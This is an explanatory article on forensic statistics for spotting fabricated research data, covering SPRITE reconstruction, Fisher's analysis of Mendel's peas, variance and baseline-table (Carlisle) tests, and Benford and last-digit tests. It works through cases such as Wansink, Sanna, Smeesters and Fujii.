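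With a standard deviation of 1.90, exactly one data set fits: thirteen 1s, one 4 and six 5s. Such a split is possible but odd for a question about, say, satisfaction with a meal. It would be less odd for a bitterly contested moral question, where answers clustered in the middle might be suspicious. Whether a distribution is strange therefore depends on how people normally answer that kind of question, which a reconstruction program cannot determine.

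A complete list can at least show whether every possible data set is strange. The introduction to *unsum*, Jung's package, uses an example with 130 people, a 1-to-5 scale, a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9. CLOSURE finds 5,359 data sets, in which an average of 115 people chose 1 or 5. Even among the least polarised data sets, the average is 109. The package also calculates a "horns index", the variance divided by the largest variance the scale allows, which runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when half the group is at each end. The index adds little to the printed standard deviation, because it is nearly that number squared and rescaled. All eight data sets in the table score 0.46, although their shapes differ.

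At the original 1.39, several of the eight data sets look ordinary, so we can't tell whether the figures came from a real survey or from someone who made up 20 believable answers.

Other facts in the paper can narrow the search. If the text adds that nobody chose 5, only the top row of the table survives. If it says half the group chose 4 or 5, no row survives, and the text contradicts the table. Heathers and colleagues found such a contradiction in a 2003 paper on comfort food by Brian Wansink's group. It reported that 77% of men rated steak 4 or 5, but that the mean was only 3.2. Even if all the other men had answered 1, the mean would have been at least about 3.3. The journal said it would look into the matter, but Heathers and colleagues had heard of no decision by May 2018.

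### Forty carrots

SPRITE has been applied to a 2012 paper by Wansink and three co-authors, which reported that schoolchildren ate more carrots when the label read "X-ray Vision Carrots". In a comparison group with no label, 45 children, described as 8 to 11 years old, took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. The paper gave these figures to one decimal place, which is too imprecise to be checked with GRIM or GRIMMER for a group this size. Since nobody can take fewer than zero carrots, such a large standard deviation means that some children must have taken a great many.

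Heathers first generated 500 data sets with no upper limit on helping size and noted the largest helping in each. HackerNoon's *Introducing SPRITE and the Case of the Carthorse Child* reports that this pointed to a child with about 60 carrots. To see how much food that was, Heathers bought some carrots and found that 60 small baby carrots weighed about three quarters of a pound. The post also includes the caveat that SPRITE might be wrong or that Heathers might have made a bad assumption.

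In the later SPRITE paper, Heathers and colleagues set a maximum number of carrots per child, because searching without a limit can produce unrealistic data. They raised the maximum one carrot at a time until a solution appeared, at 41. But 40 is enough, since 21 children with 40 carrots, one with 25, one with 8 and 22 with none give the printed mean and standard deviation. With a maximum of 39, the standard deviation cannot exceed 19.5. So if the printed figures were right, at least one child took 40 carrots or more, and if nobody took more than 40, nearly half the group took that many and most of the rest took none.

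In all three groups, the carrots eaten and the carrots left over also added up to more than the carrots taken. Wansink suggested to Retraction Watch that some had been lost, for example dropped on the floor, but lost carrots would have made the sum smaller than the number taken. Heathers and colleagues sent their concerns to the journal in March 2017.

The authors published a long correction in February 2018. It changed every mean in the table and enlarged two of the groups. The children had been 3 to 5 years old, and the carrots were "matchstick carrots", or thin strips. Forty or even sixty strips is a believable helping. The reconstruction had shown that the paper could not accurately describe children taking whole carrots, but not whether the error was in the numbers or in the word "carrots".

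Nobody could compare the reconstruction with the original data, because the authors released only the enlarged data set. Critics found further problems in that data set, including an apparent lack of random assignment in some subgroups. The journal retracted the paper in 2018, citing a problem with the "funding attribution".

### Unknown scales, missing answers and continuous data

The carrot study had no fixed upper limit, and many papers don't state the limits of a scale. A wrong guess can make an ordinary result look impossible. The standard deviation of 1.95 cannot occur on a scale from 1 to 5, but it can on a scale from 1 to 6, with ten 1s, five 2s, one 3 and four 6s. If the paper gives the lowest and highest answers that people chose, Jung advises using those, since they narrow the search further.

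Missing answers reduce the sample size, which changes the total and the sum of squares, so a careful checker repeats the search for every plausible number of respondents. In the example, eight data sets fit if all 20 people answered, and none fit if only 19, 18 or 17 did, which is mild evidence that the reported sample size is correct. For scores that average several questions, *rsprite2*, another R package, lets the user enter the number of questions.

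Continuous measurements such as weight are harder to check because so many data sets fit the reported statistics that a search can rarely prove those statistics impossible. SPRITE can still show roughly what the data might look like by treating the values as whole numbers. Heathers and colleagues imagine 450 people who each receive 50 grams of chocolate and eat 42.7 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 7.4. The reconstructions suggest that about a third ate all 50 grams.

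Lortz's master's thesis, *Advancing Replication Study Decision-Making with DISCOURSE* (2025), extended reconstruction to continuous data and to tables of several variables analysed together. The program, DISCOURSE, adjusts simulated data until their statistics are close enough to the printed ones, so a failed run does not prove that no matching data set exists. Lortz wrote it to help researchers decide which studies to repeat, but a fabricator could use the same kind of search to invent raw data for a finished paper.

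The software also has faults. According to Jung's manual, the rounding options are not fully implemented, so CLOSURE accepts values exactly on a rounding boundary even when the chosen rounding method would exclude them. According to release notes on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, one plotting function had returned clearly wrong results for scales that did not start at 1. In the same notes, from September 2026, Jung is more cautious than before about what users can infer from CLOSURE and SPRITE, and says that both methods still need validation.

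## Too little variation: implausible variances and baseline tables

Invented figures pass GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE if they are arithmetically possible, but comparing several groups can still provide evidence of fabrication. Genuine samples differ from one another by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much variation to expect. People who invent data tend to make their groups too similar.

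The statistician Ronald Fisher wrote in 1936 that fictitious data will usually match expectation more closely than genuine data do, because most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations.

### Mendel's peas

Fisher was examining the work of Gregor Mendel, the monk whose breeding experiments with peas founded genetics. In one experiment Mendel bred from hybrids of round-seeded and wrinkled-seeded plants. His theory predicted three round seeds for every wrinkled one, or 5,493 of the 7,324 seeds, and he counted 5,474.

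Fisher measured such gaps with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = sum over all categories of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

For the seeds, χ² is 19² ÷ 5,493 + 19² ÷ 1,831, or about 0.26. If the theory is right, χ² averages 1 in an experiment with two categories and is 0.26 or less about 39% of the time, so one result this close to the expected counts is unremarkable.

Fisher then added up the values for all the experiments. The total should have been around 84, but it was 41.6. Scientists normally use the test to detect a poor fit, but Fisher used it to check whether the fit was too close. He found that chance would produce so close a fit only about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000.

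Fisher's other argument concerned a mistake in one of Mendel's predictions. Some plants with the dominant form of a trait breed true, and others also carry the hidden form. To tell them apart, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and classed it as true-breeding if all ten showed the dominant form. But each offspring of a carrier has a three-in-four chance of showing that form, so about 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of carriers are misclassified as true-breeding. Mendel's theory predicted 200 true-breeding plants among 600 without correcting for this error, and about 222 with the correction. He reported 201. A later experiment also gave a result close to the uncorrected prediction, and Fisher put the odds of both deviations favoring Mendel's predictions this much at 1 in 444.

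Fisher suggested that an assistant who knew the expected results had deceived Mendel. *Mendel the fraud?* (Radick, 2022) quotes a private letter in which Fisher called the data "practically all faked" but kept his faith in Mendel's honesty. In 1901, the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon had already noticed the data's close fit to the expected results.

Later scholars looked for innocent explanations. Some suggested that peas naturally produce steadier ratios than chance would, but a review titled *Mendel* reports that other geneticists' pea counts, published since 1927, refute this. Pires and Branco proposed that Mendel repeated experiments that had turned out badly and reported only the better result. When they simulated this for every experiment with a p-value below about 0.2, roughly a third of the simulated sets of experiments fit the theory at least as well as his did. This habit would have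 pulled his counts towards his prediction just as easily if the prediction had been wrong.

Mendel's paper supports this explanation only in part. It mentions several further experiments without giving their counts, but when Mendel repeated the experiment with the worst fit, he printed both results. The pea geneticist Noel Ellis and colleagues defend Mendel's statistics in *Mendel's pea crosses*. Fisher's arithmetic has held up well, but nobody knows after nearly ninety years whether someone altered the counts, selected them or classified doubtful peas too generously.

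### Standard deviations that barely differ

Standard deviations also vary by chance from sample to sample. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the standard error of a standard deviation (the typical size of its chance variation) is roughly

SD ÷ √(2(*n* − 1))

With 15 people per group and a true standard deviation of 25, the standard error of each group's standard deviation is 25 ÷ √28, or about 4.7. Three such groups might have standard deviations of 21, 25 and 30, but 24.58, 25.09 and 25.65 would be surprisingly close together.

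Those last three figures come from a 2011 paper by the social psychologist Lawrence Sanna and three colleagues. In the experiment, people went up onto a theatre stage, went down into the orchestra pit or stayed on the level, then poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. People on the stage poured 39.74 grams on average and people in the pit 85.74, yet the spread was almost the same in each group.

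*Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) used simulation to test how often chance would produce standard deviations as similar as the reported ones. Each of the 100,000 simulated experiments drew three groups of 15 from bell curves with the reported means and a shared standard deviation of 25.11. Using one shared value favours the innocent explanation, because any true difference between the groups would tend to make the sample standard deviations less similar. Even so, only 1.3% of the simulated experiments had standard deviations as similar as the reported ones.

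The figures for the paper's two other experiments were 5.3% and 2.6%. None of the three results would justify an accusation on its own, so Simonsohn combined them. He divided the spread of each experiment's standard deviations by their standard error, which puts grams of sauce and minutes of effort on the same scale. These ratios averaged 17%, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had an average that low.

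Simonsohn had tested the paper because its figures looked odd, but anyone who reads enough papers will come across odd figures. He therefore checked whether the pattern appeared elsewhere. In all 17 sets of conditions from Sanna's papers, the spread was at most 25% of a standard error. It was that low in only four of 39 sets from other authors in the same journal.

Sanna's raw data ruled out a printing error. Simonsohn repeated the simulation by drawing from the actual observations, which preserved any unusual features of the measurements, and got a similar probability. The gap between the highest and lowest values was also nearly constant, at 76, 76 and 74 in the three groups of one experiment, although extreme values usually vary a great deal between small samples.

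A university committee investigated, and Sanna resigned. Simonsohn's paper includes no explanation from Sanna. The 2012 draft called this case and a second one fraud, but the abstract of the published version, *Just Post It* (*Psychological Science*, 2013), calls them "suspected fraud".

### Means that barely differ

The second case concerned Dirk Smeesters, a psychologist at Erasmus University Rotterdam. In one of his experiments, 169 people received instructions in a red, blue or white folder, wrote about a model or professor who was either famous or typical, and then answered 20 general-knowledge questions. Smeesters and a junior colleague predicted high scores in six of the twelve conditions and low scores in the other six.

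The six high means all lay between 11.43 and 12.07. With about 14 people in each condition and a standard deviation near 2.9, chance alone should give such means a standard deviation of about 2.9 ÷ √14, or 0.8. The high means had a standard deviation of only 0.23, and the low means 0.24. In 100,000 simulations, 21 produced means this similar, even though the simulations assumed that all six conditions in each set had the same true mean.

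The data Smeesters sent Simonsohn contained a different anomaly. In all twelve conditions, the most common score appeared only two or three times. Someone who makes up test scores may avoid giving many people the same score, just as people who make up coin tosses avoid long runs of heads. Simonsohn redrew the scores at random from the data 100,000 times, and only 21 of the draws spread them as evenly. This evidence is largely separate from the similar means, because the two patterns seldom occurred together in the simulations.

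A file from another Smeesters study listed the most that each participant would pay for two nearly identical T-shirts. People who offer more for one shirt should also offer more for the other, since some people are richer or like T-shirts more. When Simonsohn reran the study, the correlation between the two prices was 0.80. In Smeesters's file it was −0.67, so people who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other. Real participants also favour multiples of five, but in the file these were no more common than among random numbers.

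Smeesters told the university's committee that he might have made coding mistakes on two questions, and that dropping inattentive participants could explain the similar means. Simonsohn answered that scoring answers with the wrong key adds noise, which would make the means differ more, and that dropping careless answers shrinks the standard deviations, which makes the remaining differences look larger by comparison. The second reply is not conclusive, because removing inconvenient participants can also bring means closer together, although that would not explain the T-shirt prices.

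Discover reports that the committee judged the results in two papers highly unlikely. Smeesters could not produce the raw data behind them and said he had cherry-picked data to get a significant result. The university accepted his resignation in June 2012, and the two papers were due for retraction. Akst writes in *Misconduct Shakeup* that the committee had "no confidence" in the scientific integrity of the studies.

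Excessive similarity also appears in the work of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist whose fraud came to light in 2011 through whistleblowers. Data Colada, a blog on research data, reports that the pattern goes back at least to his dissertation.

Simonsohn also describes a third suspicious author, whom he does not name. He is almost certain that fraud took place, but without the raw data nobody can confirm the suspicion or clear the author. He recommends that anyone attempting such an analysis test several papers by the same author, compare them with similar work by others, write to the author privately, allow plenty of time for a reply, and take any remaining suspicion only to the bodies that investigate misconduct. The Medical Evidence Project does nearly the opposite and goes straight to the press.

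### The Carlisle method

Simonsohn had to assume how the groups would vary, but in a randomised trial the design determines this. Most trial reports include a baseline table, which lists averages for each group before treatment, such as age and weight. Any differences between the groups in that table should be due to chance, whether or not the treatment works. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, developed a test of whether the differences are consistent with chance.

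The first step is to calculate a p-value for each continuous variable from the printed means, standard deviations and group sizes. Suppose two groups of 50 have average ages of 54.0 and 54.3, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2, so the averages are 0.15 standard errors apart and the p-value is 0.88. Carlisle calculates the p-value in two or three ways, one of them a simulation, and keeps the one closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious.

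The second step combines the p-values. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, follow Carlisle in first subtracting each from 1, so that 0.88 becomes 0.12. They then use a procedure called Stouffer's method. It converts every value into a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve, adds the z-scores, divides by the square root of their number and converts the answer back into a probability. Suppose the trial has three more variables:

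| Variable | p-value | 1 − p | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.88 | 0.12 | −1.18 |
| Weight | 0.85 | 0.15 | −1.04 |
| Blood pressure | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.64 |
| Heart rate | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.84 |

The four z-scores add up to −4.70. Dividing by √4 gives −2.35, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.009. Each pair of averages looks ordinary, but if the variables are independent, fewer than one in a hundred genuine trials would have groups this similar overall.

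On this scale, a combined value near 0 means the groups are too alike, and a value near 1 means they are too different. Some studies skip the subtraction, which reverses the scale, so 0.996 meant "too alike" in the spine-trial survey. Someone who wanted the table to look well balanced may have made the groups too alike. Groups that are too different may result from faulty randomisation, a reporting error, or a fabricator who did not know how small chance differences usually are.

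### Fujii's dogs, and variables that move together

Carlisle's best-known target was Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist. In 2012 Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's trials and found that proper randomisation was very unlikely to have produced their baseline figures. An investigation followed, and Klang and Olsson count 172 papers retracted as a result. *Dozens of recent clinical trials may contain wrong or falsified data* (Buranyi and Devlin, 2017) gives a total of 183 retracted papers and reports that investigators found fabricated data in many of them.

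One of Fujii's experiments assigned 24 dogs to three doses of a sedative. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, compared two of the dose groups on eight baseline variables. They converted each difference into a z-score, squared it and added up the squares. In genuine data the total should average 8, but here it was 0.26. If the eight variables were independent, the probability of a total that low would be about 1 in 100,000.

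But several of the variables were blood pressures, which tend to rise and fall together, so one lucky draw can make them all look balanced and the test counts the same coincidence several times. Proschan and Shaw found that if every pair of z-scores had a correlation of 0.9, which they considered unrealistically high, the probability would rise to 0.0055. With perfect correlation it would be 0.14, which would not be evidence of fabrication.

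Rounding also weakens the evidence. Three of the pressures had the same whole-number average in both groups, such as 5 and 5. Averages of 4.6 and 5.4 would also round to 5 and 5, and a gap of that size is quite normal with eight dogs per group and a standard deviation of 2. Allowing for typical differences hidden by rounding raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, still assuming independence. That is low enough to justify an investigation, but not to conclude fabrication without one.

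Correlation among the z-scores raises the false-alarm rate more in longer tables. Proschan and Shaw considered a test that should falsely flag 5% of genuine trials. If the z-scores have a correlation of 0.5, the test flags 15% of genuine trials with ten baseline variables and 54% of those with a hundred.

### The survey of 5,087 trials

Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) then applied the method to 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in eight journals, six of them in anaesthesia. If every trial had been properly randomised and reported, about 10% would have combined values within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The actual share was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones.

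With a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the method flagged 82 unretracted trials and eight retracted ones, seven of them Fujii's. It missed the other 64 retracted trials. Journals had retracted some trials for lack of ethical approval, which does not affect a baseline table, but the number missed still shows that a clean result is weak evidence that a trial's data are genuine.

The most extreme results, such as the probabilities below 1 in 10¹⁵ for 43 unretracted trials, often point to a labelling mistake rather than fabrication. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, and authors sometimes label one as the other. Suppose two groups of 50 differ in mean age by two years and the true standard deviation is 10. The difference is then one standard error, which is ordinary. If the table gives the standard error of each mean, 1.41, as the standard deviation,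 the difference appears to be seven standard errors.

Carlisle listed fraud, unintentional error, correlation and stratified allocation among the possible causes. Stratified allocation randomises people separately within categories such as age bands, which makes the groups more alike than simple randomisation would. Assigning whole families or clinics together makes the groups less alike, because people in one household or town resemble each other.

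Both kinds of innocent explanation emerged after the survey. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *Carlisle Method Take 3* (2026), some of the flagged papers had mislabelled their statistics. In the most notable case, the researchers had not clearly explained how they selected their samples and had to revise their results without some of the original data.

Even so, the method has a strong record against prolific fabricators. Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* reports that variants of it helped expose three of the six scientists with the most retractions. All three had published many trials, which made the method more effective because a small excess of similarity that proves nothing in one table can become overwhelming evidence across dozens.

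Klang and Olsson recently applied the method to medicine as a whole. Of 568 trials indexed by PubMed in February 2022, 26.2% had extreme values. Most of the excess was at the "too different" end, with 18.3% of trials against an expected 5%. Another 7.9% were at the "too alike" end.

Klang and Olsson conclude that the excess indicates problems with randomisation, but their further analyses make that doubtful for the trials whose groups look too alike. When they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between baseline variables, the share of such trials fell to 3.3%, below what chance predicts. The excess of trials whose groups look too different remained at every correlation they tried, although it fell from 18.3% to 8.1% at a correlation of 0.8. Confusion between standard errors and standard deviations could explain 32 of the 149 extreme trials. Stratified trials were no more likely to have extreme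 values than the others.

### Corrected versions

Carlisle used only continuous variables, but others have extended the method to yes-or-no characteristics such as sex. Tausk (2022) showed that a naive extension gives p-values that are wrong by orders of magnitude. If two groups of ten people are drawn at random from a population that is half female, they have the same number of women 18% of the time. The p-value is then exactly 1, which Stouffer's method converts into an infinite z-score, so a common coincidence looks like certain proof of manipulation.

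Several researchers have changed the test to reduce false positives. Proschan and Shaw recommend assuming a high correlation, such as 0.75 between every pair of z-scores, and investigating only trials that still look suspicious. They advise against assuming perfect correlation because the test would then almost never flag a trial. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* addresses rounding and similar problems by replacing the theoretical distribution of p-values with the one Bolland and colleagues had observed in many authentic trials. If rounding makes genuine p-values cluster, the reference values cluster in the same way.

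Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, dropped the p-values altogether. His model expresses each difference between groups as a *t* statistic, the difference divided by its standard error, and estimates whether a trial's *t* statistics are more tightly or more widely spread than chance would make them. It can use percentages as well as averages. He compared it on simulated trials with a test of whether the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a close relative of Carlisle's method:

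| Simulated trials | Flagged by the p-value test | Flagged by Barnett's model |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, skewed data | 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Genuine, small groups, yes-or-no data | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Genuine, heavily rounded | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Genuine, strongly correlated | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Groups too alike | 95.0% | 16.0% |

Skewed data, such as lengths of hospital stay, contain a few very large values, and the *t*-test behind the p-values works less well on them. Barnett's model handles these data far better, but it missed 84% of the trials in which he had copied half of one group's figures into the other. It is more useful for checking a suspected author's trials together. Barnett tried it on ten trials by an anaesthetist whose work Carlisle and a colleague had already identified as problematic. When he included the percentages, it gave a strong warning from the first trial onwards.

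Barnett also wrote a program to extract baseline tables automatically and ran the model on 2,245 published trials. The model flagged the groups as too different in 18.3% of trials and too alike in 3.6%. Some of the tables were strikingly similar across groups, but many of the most extreme results came from extraction mistakes or errors in the papers. One supposed trial was actually a study that had matched its comparison group by age and sex. In another paper, the program had read "15,170 (7,213)", a mean and its standard deviation, as the three numbers 15170, 7 and 213.

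## Digit tests: Benford's law and last digits

A checker who has the raw data can also examine individual digits. Benford's law predicts how often each digit should come first in a number, as 5 does in 5,179, while the last-digit test examines the final digit, here 9. People sometimes use Benford's name for both, but the tests suit different data. Adult heights in millimetres do not follow Benford's law at all, but careful measurements of them should pass a last-digit test.

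### Why small leading digits are common

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the early pages of books of logarithms, which covered numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford found the same preference for small leading digits in about 20,000 numbers in 1938, and the pattern took his name. The share of numbers with leading digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

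A growing town illustrates why. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with 2, but a town of 9,000 needs to grow by only 11% before its population begins with 1 again. At 5% a year, doubling takes about 14 years and growing by 11% takes about two. The town needs 47 years to grow tenfold, so its population begins with 1 for 30% of that time.

The same reasoning applies to river lengths, earthquake depths and other quantities that spread fairly smoothly over several powers of ten. It fails when the range is narrow. Adult heights in metres nearly all begin with 1, the ages in a trial of people in their sixties all begin with 6, and a rating scale from 1 to 5 has no 7s. Chicago's precincts are too similar in size for the law to apply to their vote counts, but after the 2020 US presidential election some people cited the leading digits of Joe Biden's counts there as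 a sign of fraud.

The law also covers later digits, which become more even from left to right:

| Digit | Leading digit | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 30.1% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
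| 9 | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.8% |

### Testing data against Benford's law

Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, advise checkers to decide whether the data should follow the law before testing them, and to have at least about 200 values. Above roughly 3,000 values, even the tiny departures found in all real data become statistically significant, so *How much is too much?* (2025) proposes a measure of how large the divergence is.

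Eckhartt and Ruxton's preferred test compares the average leading digit with 3.44, the average under Benford's law:

χ² = *N* × (average digit − 3.44)² ÷ 6.06

If data follow Benford's law, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 one time in twenty. For 200 values with an average first digit of 3.8, the statistic is about 4.3, so the test flags the data.

They tried the test on five papers about animal personality, using measurements such as how long a fish takes to leave a shelter. Journals had retracted two of the papers, both on social spiders, because of irregularities in the data. The test flagged the leading and second digits of both retracted papers and flagged nothing in the other three. An ordinary chi-squared test of all nine leading digits also flagged one of the papers nobody had questioned.

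The comparison favors the test because the retracted papers supplied 1,063 and 1,436 values, while the others supplied between 106 and 316. If the retracted data had deviated just as much but contained only 164 values, like one of the comparison papers, they would also have passed the preferred test.

### Last digits

Last digits should be spread almost evenly from 0 to 9. The Office of Research Integrity's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* gives the example of a laboratory that counts the radioactivity of one sample three times and gets 5,179, 5,118 and 5,134. The instrument reports more digits than it can reproduce, so the last one is effectively random.

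The last-digit test works only if the data vary enough. For normally distributed measurements, a standard deviation of five units in the last digit is enough to keep each digit's share between 9.8% and 10.2%. Blood pH varies too little. In healthy people it mostly lies between 7.35 and 7.45, so about two-thirds of readings recorded to two decimals end in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2.

The usual check is a chi-squared test against equal frequencies. Pitt and Hill obtained 150 counts of cell colonies from an outside laboratory, with these last digits:

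| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 21 | 9 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 12 |
| Expected | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Difference squared | 36 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 182, and dividing by 15 gives a chi-squared of 12.1. With ten digits, 5% of genuine files give a value above 16.9 by chance, and about 21% give 12.1 or more. The table is therefore consistent with chance, even though 0 occurs more than twice as often as 1.

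With 150 values, a checker can detect only a strong bias. Suppose someone favours 0 and 5 so much that 30% of their numbers end in one of them, instead of the expected 20%. A checker needs about 250 values to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold. If the share is 25%, the checker needs about 1,000, because halving the bias quadruples the number needed.

Duplicated values can also make a dataset fail, even if every original value is real. Copying all 150 colony counts once would double every frequency in the table and raise chi-squared to 24.3, also double, which fails. This may be why the spider papers failed the Benford tests, since their data contained unexplained duplicates. Honest repetition has the same effect, for example when researchers fill in a missed appointment with the patient's previous reading.

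The wrong test can create an anomaly too. A widely reported paper concluded that the last digits of statistics printed in *Nature* were uneven, probably because of careless rounding. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is meant for continuous measurements, on 610 test statistics and 181 p-values. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* found no significant unevenness with a test suited to separate categories, such as the ten digits.

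### How people invent digits

Last-digit tests can reveal fabrication only if people are bad at inventing digits. In *Data fabrication*, Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995) asked volunteers to invent "pick 3" lottery numbers with digits as random as they could make them. Many could not produce an even distribution. Among the 8,280 digits, the order from most to least common was 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5.

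The volunteers did best with the leftmost of the three digits, but success in one position was not associated with success in another. Their choices also did not correlate strongly with each other, so a checker cannot look for one typical set of favourite digits. Mosimann and colleagues point out that real fabricators face a harder task, because they have to concentrate on the leftmost digits, which determine whether a result has the right size, and may not think about the last ones at all.

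The sociologist Andreas Diekmann asked people to invent regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity changes with another. According to Eckhartt and Ruxton, his work suggests that fabricators can intuitively produce plausible first digits but not plausible second digits. Second digits are therefore more useful for detecting fabrication, at least until fabricators learn Benford's law.

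People who try to be random also tend to avoid repeating digits, so invented numbers may contain too few endings such as 33 or 77. Genuine last digits should match the digit before them about 10% of the time. How strongly people avoid repeats is uncertain, because psychologists measured this in so many ways that few of the results could be compared, as Wagenaar complained in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (1972).

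### Honest data that fail

Many honest data files have digits that are not uniformly distributed. *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, from the online research integrity guide The Embassy of Good Science, therefore overstates what a failed test means when it says, "If the distribution of numbers is not uniform, the numbers are falsified."

The most common reason is rounding. Nurses who take blood pressure by hand often round to the nearest 0 or 5, and patients do the same with their own weight. *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure* describes a trial in which patients reported their weight from home. To measure rounding, the researchers divided each weight by five and compared the remainders, which should be equally common if patients report accurately. By chance, 20% of readings should end in 0 or 5, and the excess over that is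 an estimate of how many were rounded. If 300 of 1,000 readings end in 0 or 5, the estimate is 100.

With some instruments, certain last digits appear rarely or never. A kitchen scale that reads in steps of 5 grams shows only numbers ending in 0 or 5, and people reading a blood pressure gauge marked every 2 units tend to record even numbers.

Converting units also leaves gaps in the last digits. If a clinic measures height in whole inches and a researcher converts to whole centimetres, every height from five to six feet ends in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8. A chi-squared test on a few hundred patients would strongly reject the hypothesis that the last digits are uniform.

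Limits have a similar effect. Researchers who time how long an animal takes to leave its shelter usually stop after a fixed period, such as 600 seconds, and record that figure for every animal still inside. The repeated values of 600 distort the distribution of leading digits and make zeros more common among the later digits, so Eckhartt and Ruxton removed all such values before testing.

When honest people round their numbers, an even distribution of last digits can be suspicious, as it was for the T-shirt prices in Dirk Smeesters's file. Similar data from other researchers are therefore a better standard than an even distribution.

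### Hand sanitizer and number bunching

Li, Sun and Chen (2018) reported in *Psychological Science* that factory workers used much more hand sanitizer when an inferior dispenser stood beside the usual one. They posted their data, and readers at a journal club in Shanghai noticed oddities in it. Yu, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) then described in *In Press at Psychological Science* the problems with the digits.

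The paper said that the scale in its first experiment measured in steps of 5 grams, but 8.4% of the weights were not multiples of five. The paper's correction said that staff might sometimes have used scales with steps of 1, 2 or 3 grams. That could explain why other last digits appeared, but not why 3 and 7 were far too common. A 1-gram scale should produce all last digits about equally often, and so should a 3-gram scale, because multiples of three can end in any digit. A 2-gram scale produces only even digits.

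The other two experiments used scales accurate to a hundredth of a gram, so the last digit should be close to random. In the second experiment, 1,600 weights gave a chi-squared of 43.45, far above the 16.9 threshold. In the third, a weight was about three times as likely to end in 6 as in 3. Yu and colleagues also checked four unrelated data sets measured in grams, including soup consumption and the size of bullfrogs, and found that the last digits were evenly distributed in all of them.

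Simonsohn then noticed that whole numbers repeated too often, such as 58.36, which appeared eight times in the third experiment. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, measures this with the average frequency:

average frequency = sum of *f*² ÷ sum of *f*

Here *f* is the number of times each distinct value occurs. In the data set 11, 15, 15, one value occurs once and the other twice, so the average frequency is (1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 1.67.

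To estimate how much repetition to expect, Simonsohn split each weight into whole grams and a decimal part, shuffled the decimals among the observations and recalculated the average frequency. For example, 52.45 and 58.36 might become 52.36 and 58.45. Shuffling preserves how often each decimal occurs, so an uneven set of last digits cannot by itself make the real data look bunched.

In the second experiment, only 23 of 10,000 shuffled data sets had as much repetition as the original. In the third, the chance of that much repetition was less than one in a million. The test did not flag a simulated data set or the weights from a different study, which was about the carcasses on which some animals raise their young.

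The bunching did not look like innocent rounding, because the most common values were not round numbers and removing the round ones made the bunching more extreme. The same decimals were also common in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.54, although different people had weighed the sanitizer on different scales in different factories three years apart.

Yu and colleagues said they had not identified who caused the problems. The original paper's authors replied that they could not explain some of the peculiarities and that many other people had handled the data. The journal published an expression of concern. The paper's first two authors asked for it to be retracted after reading a draft of Simonsohn's analysis and consulting statisticians.

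Number bunching works here because a hundredth of a gram is far more precise than anyone needs. Ratings and small counts repeat naturally, so a checker has to compare groups within the study or supply a separate model of how often genuine values should repeat.

### Digit tests in misconduct cases

The Office of Research Integrity describes two cases in which digit tests agreed with other evidence. In one, a researcher's notebook listed radioactivity counts for spots that nobody had cut out of the experimental sheets, so the counting machine could not have measured them. The last digits of these counts were unevenly distributed, while those of counts backed by the machine's printed tapes were not. The researcher accepted a three-year exclusion from federal funding.

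In the other case, the notebooks did not support one column of a published table, and only that column failed the test. The paper was withdrawn, and the government recovered over $1 million from two universities in a related settlement. In both cases, physical records had already identified the doubtful numbers, so these successes show that invented digits can look different from real ones, but not how often the test would find them without such records.

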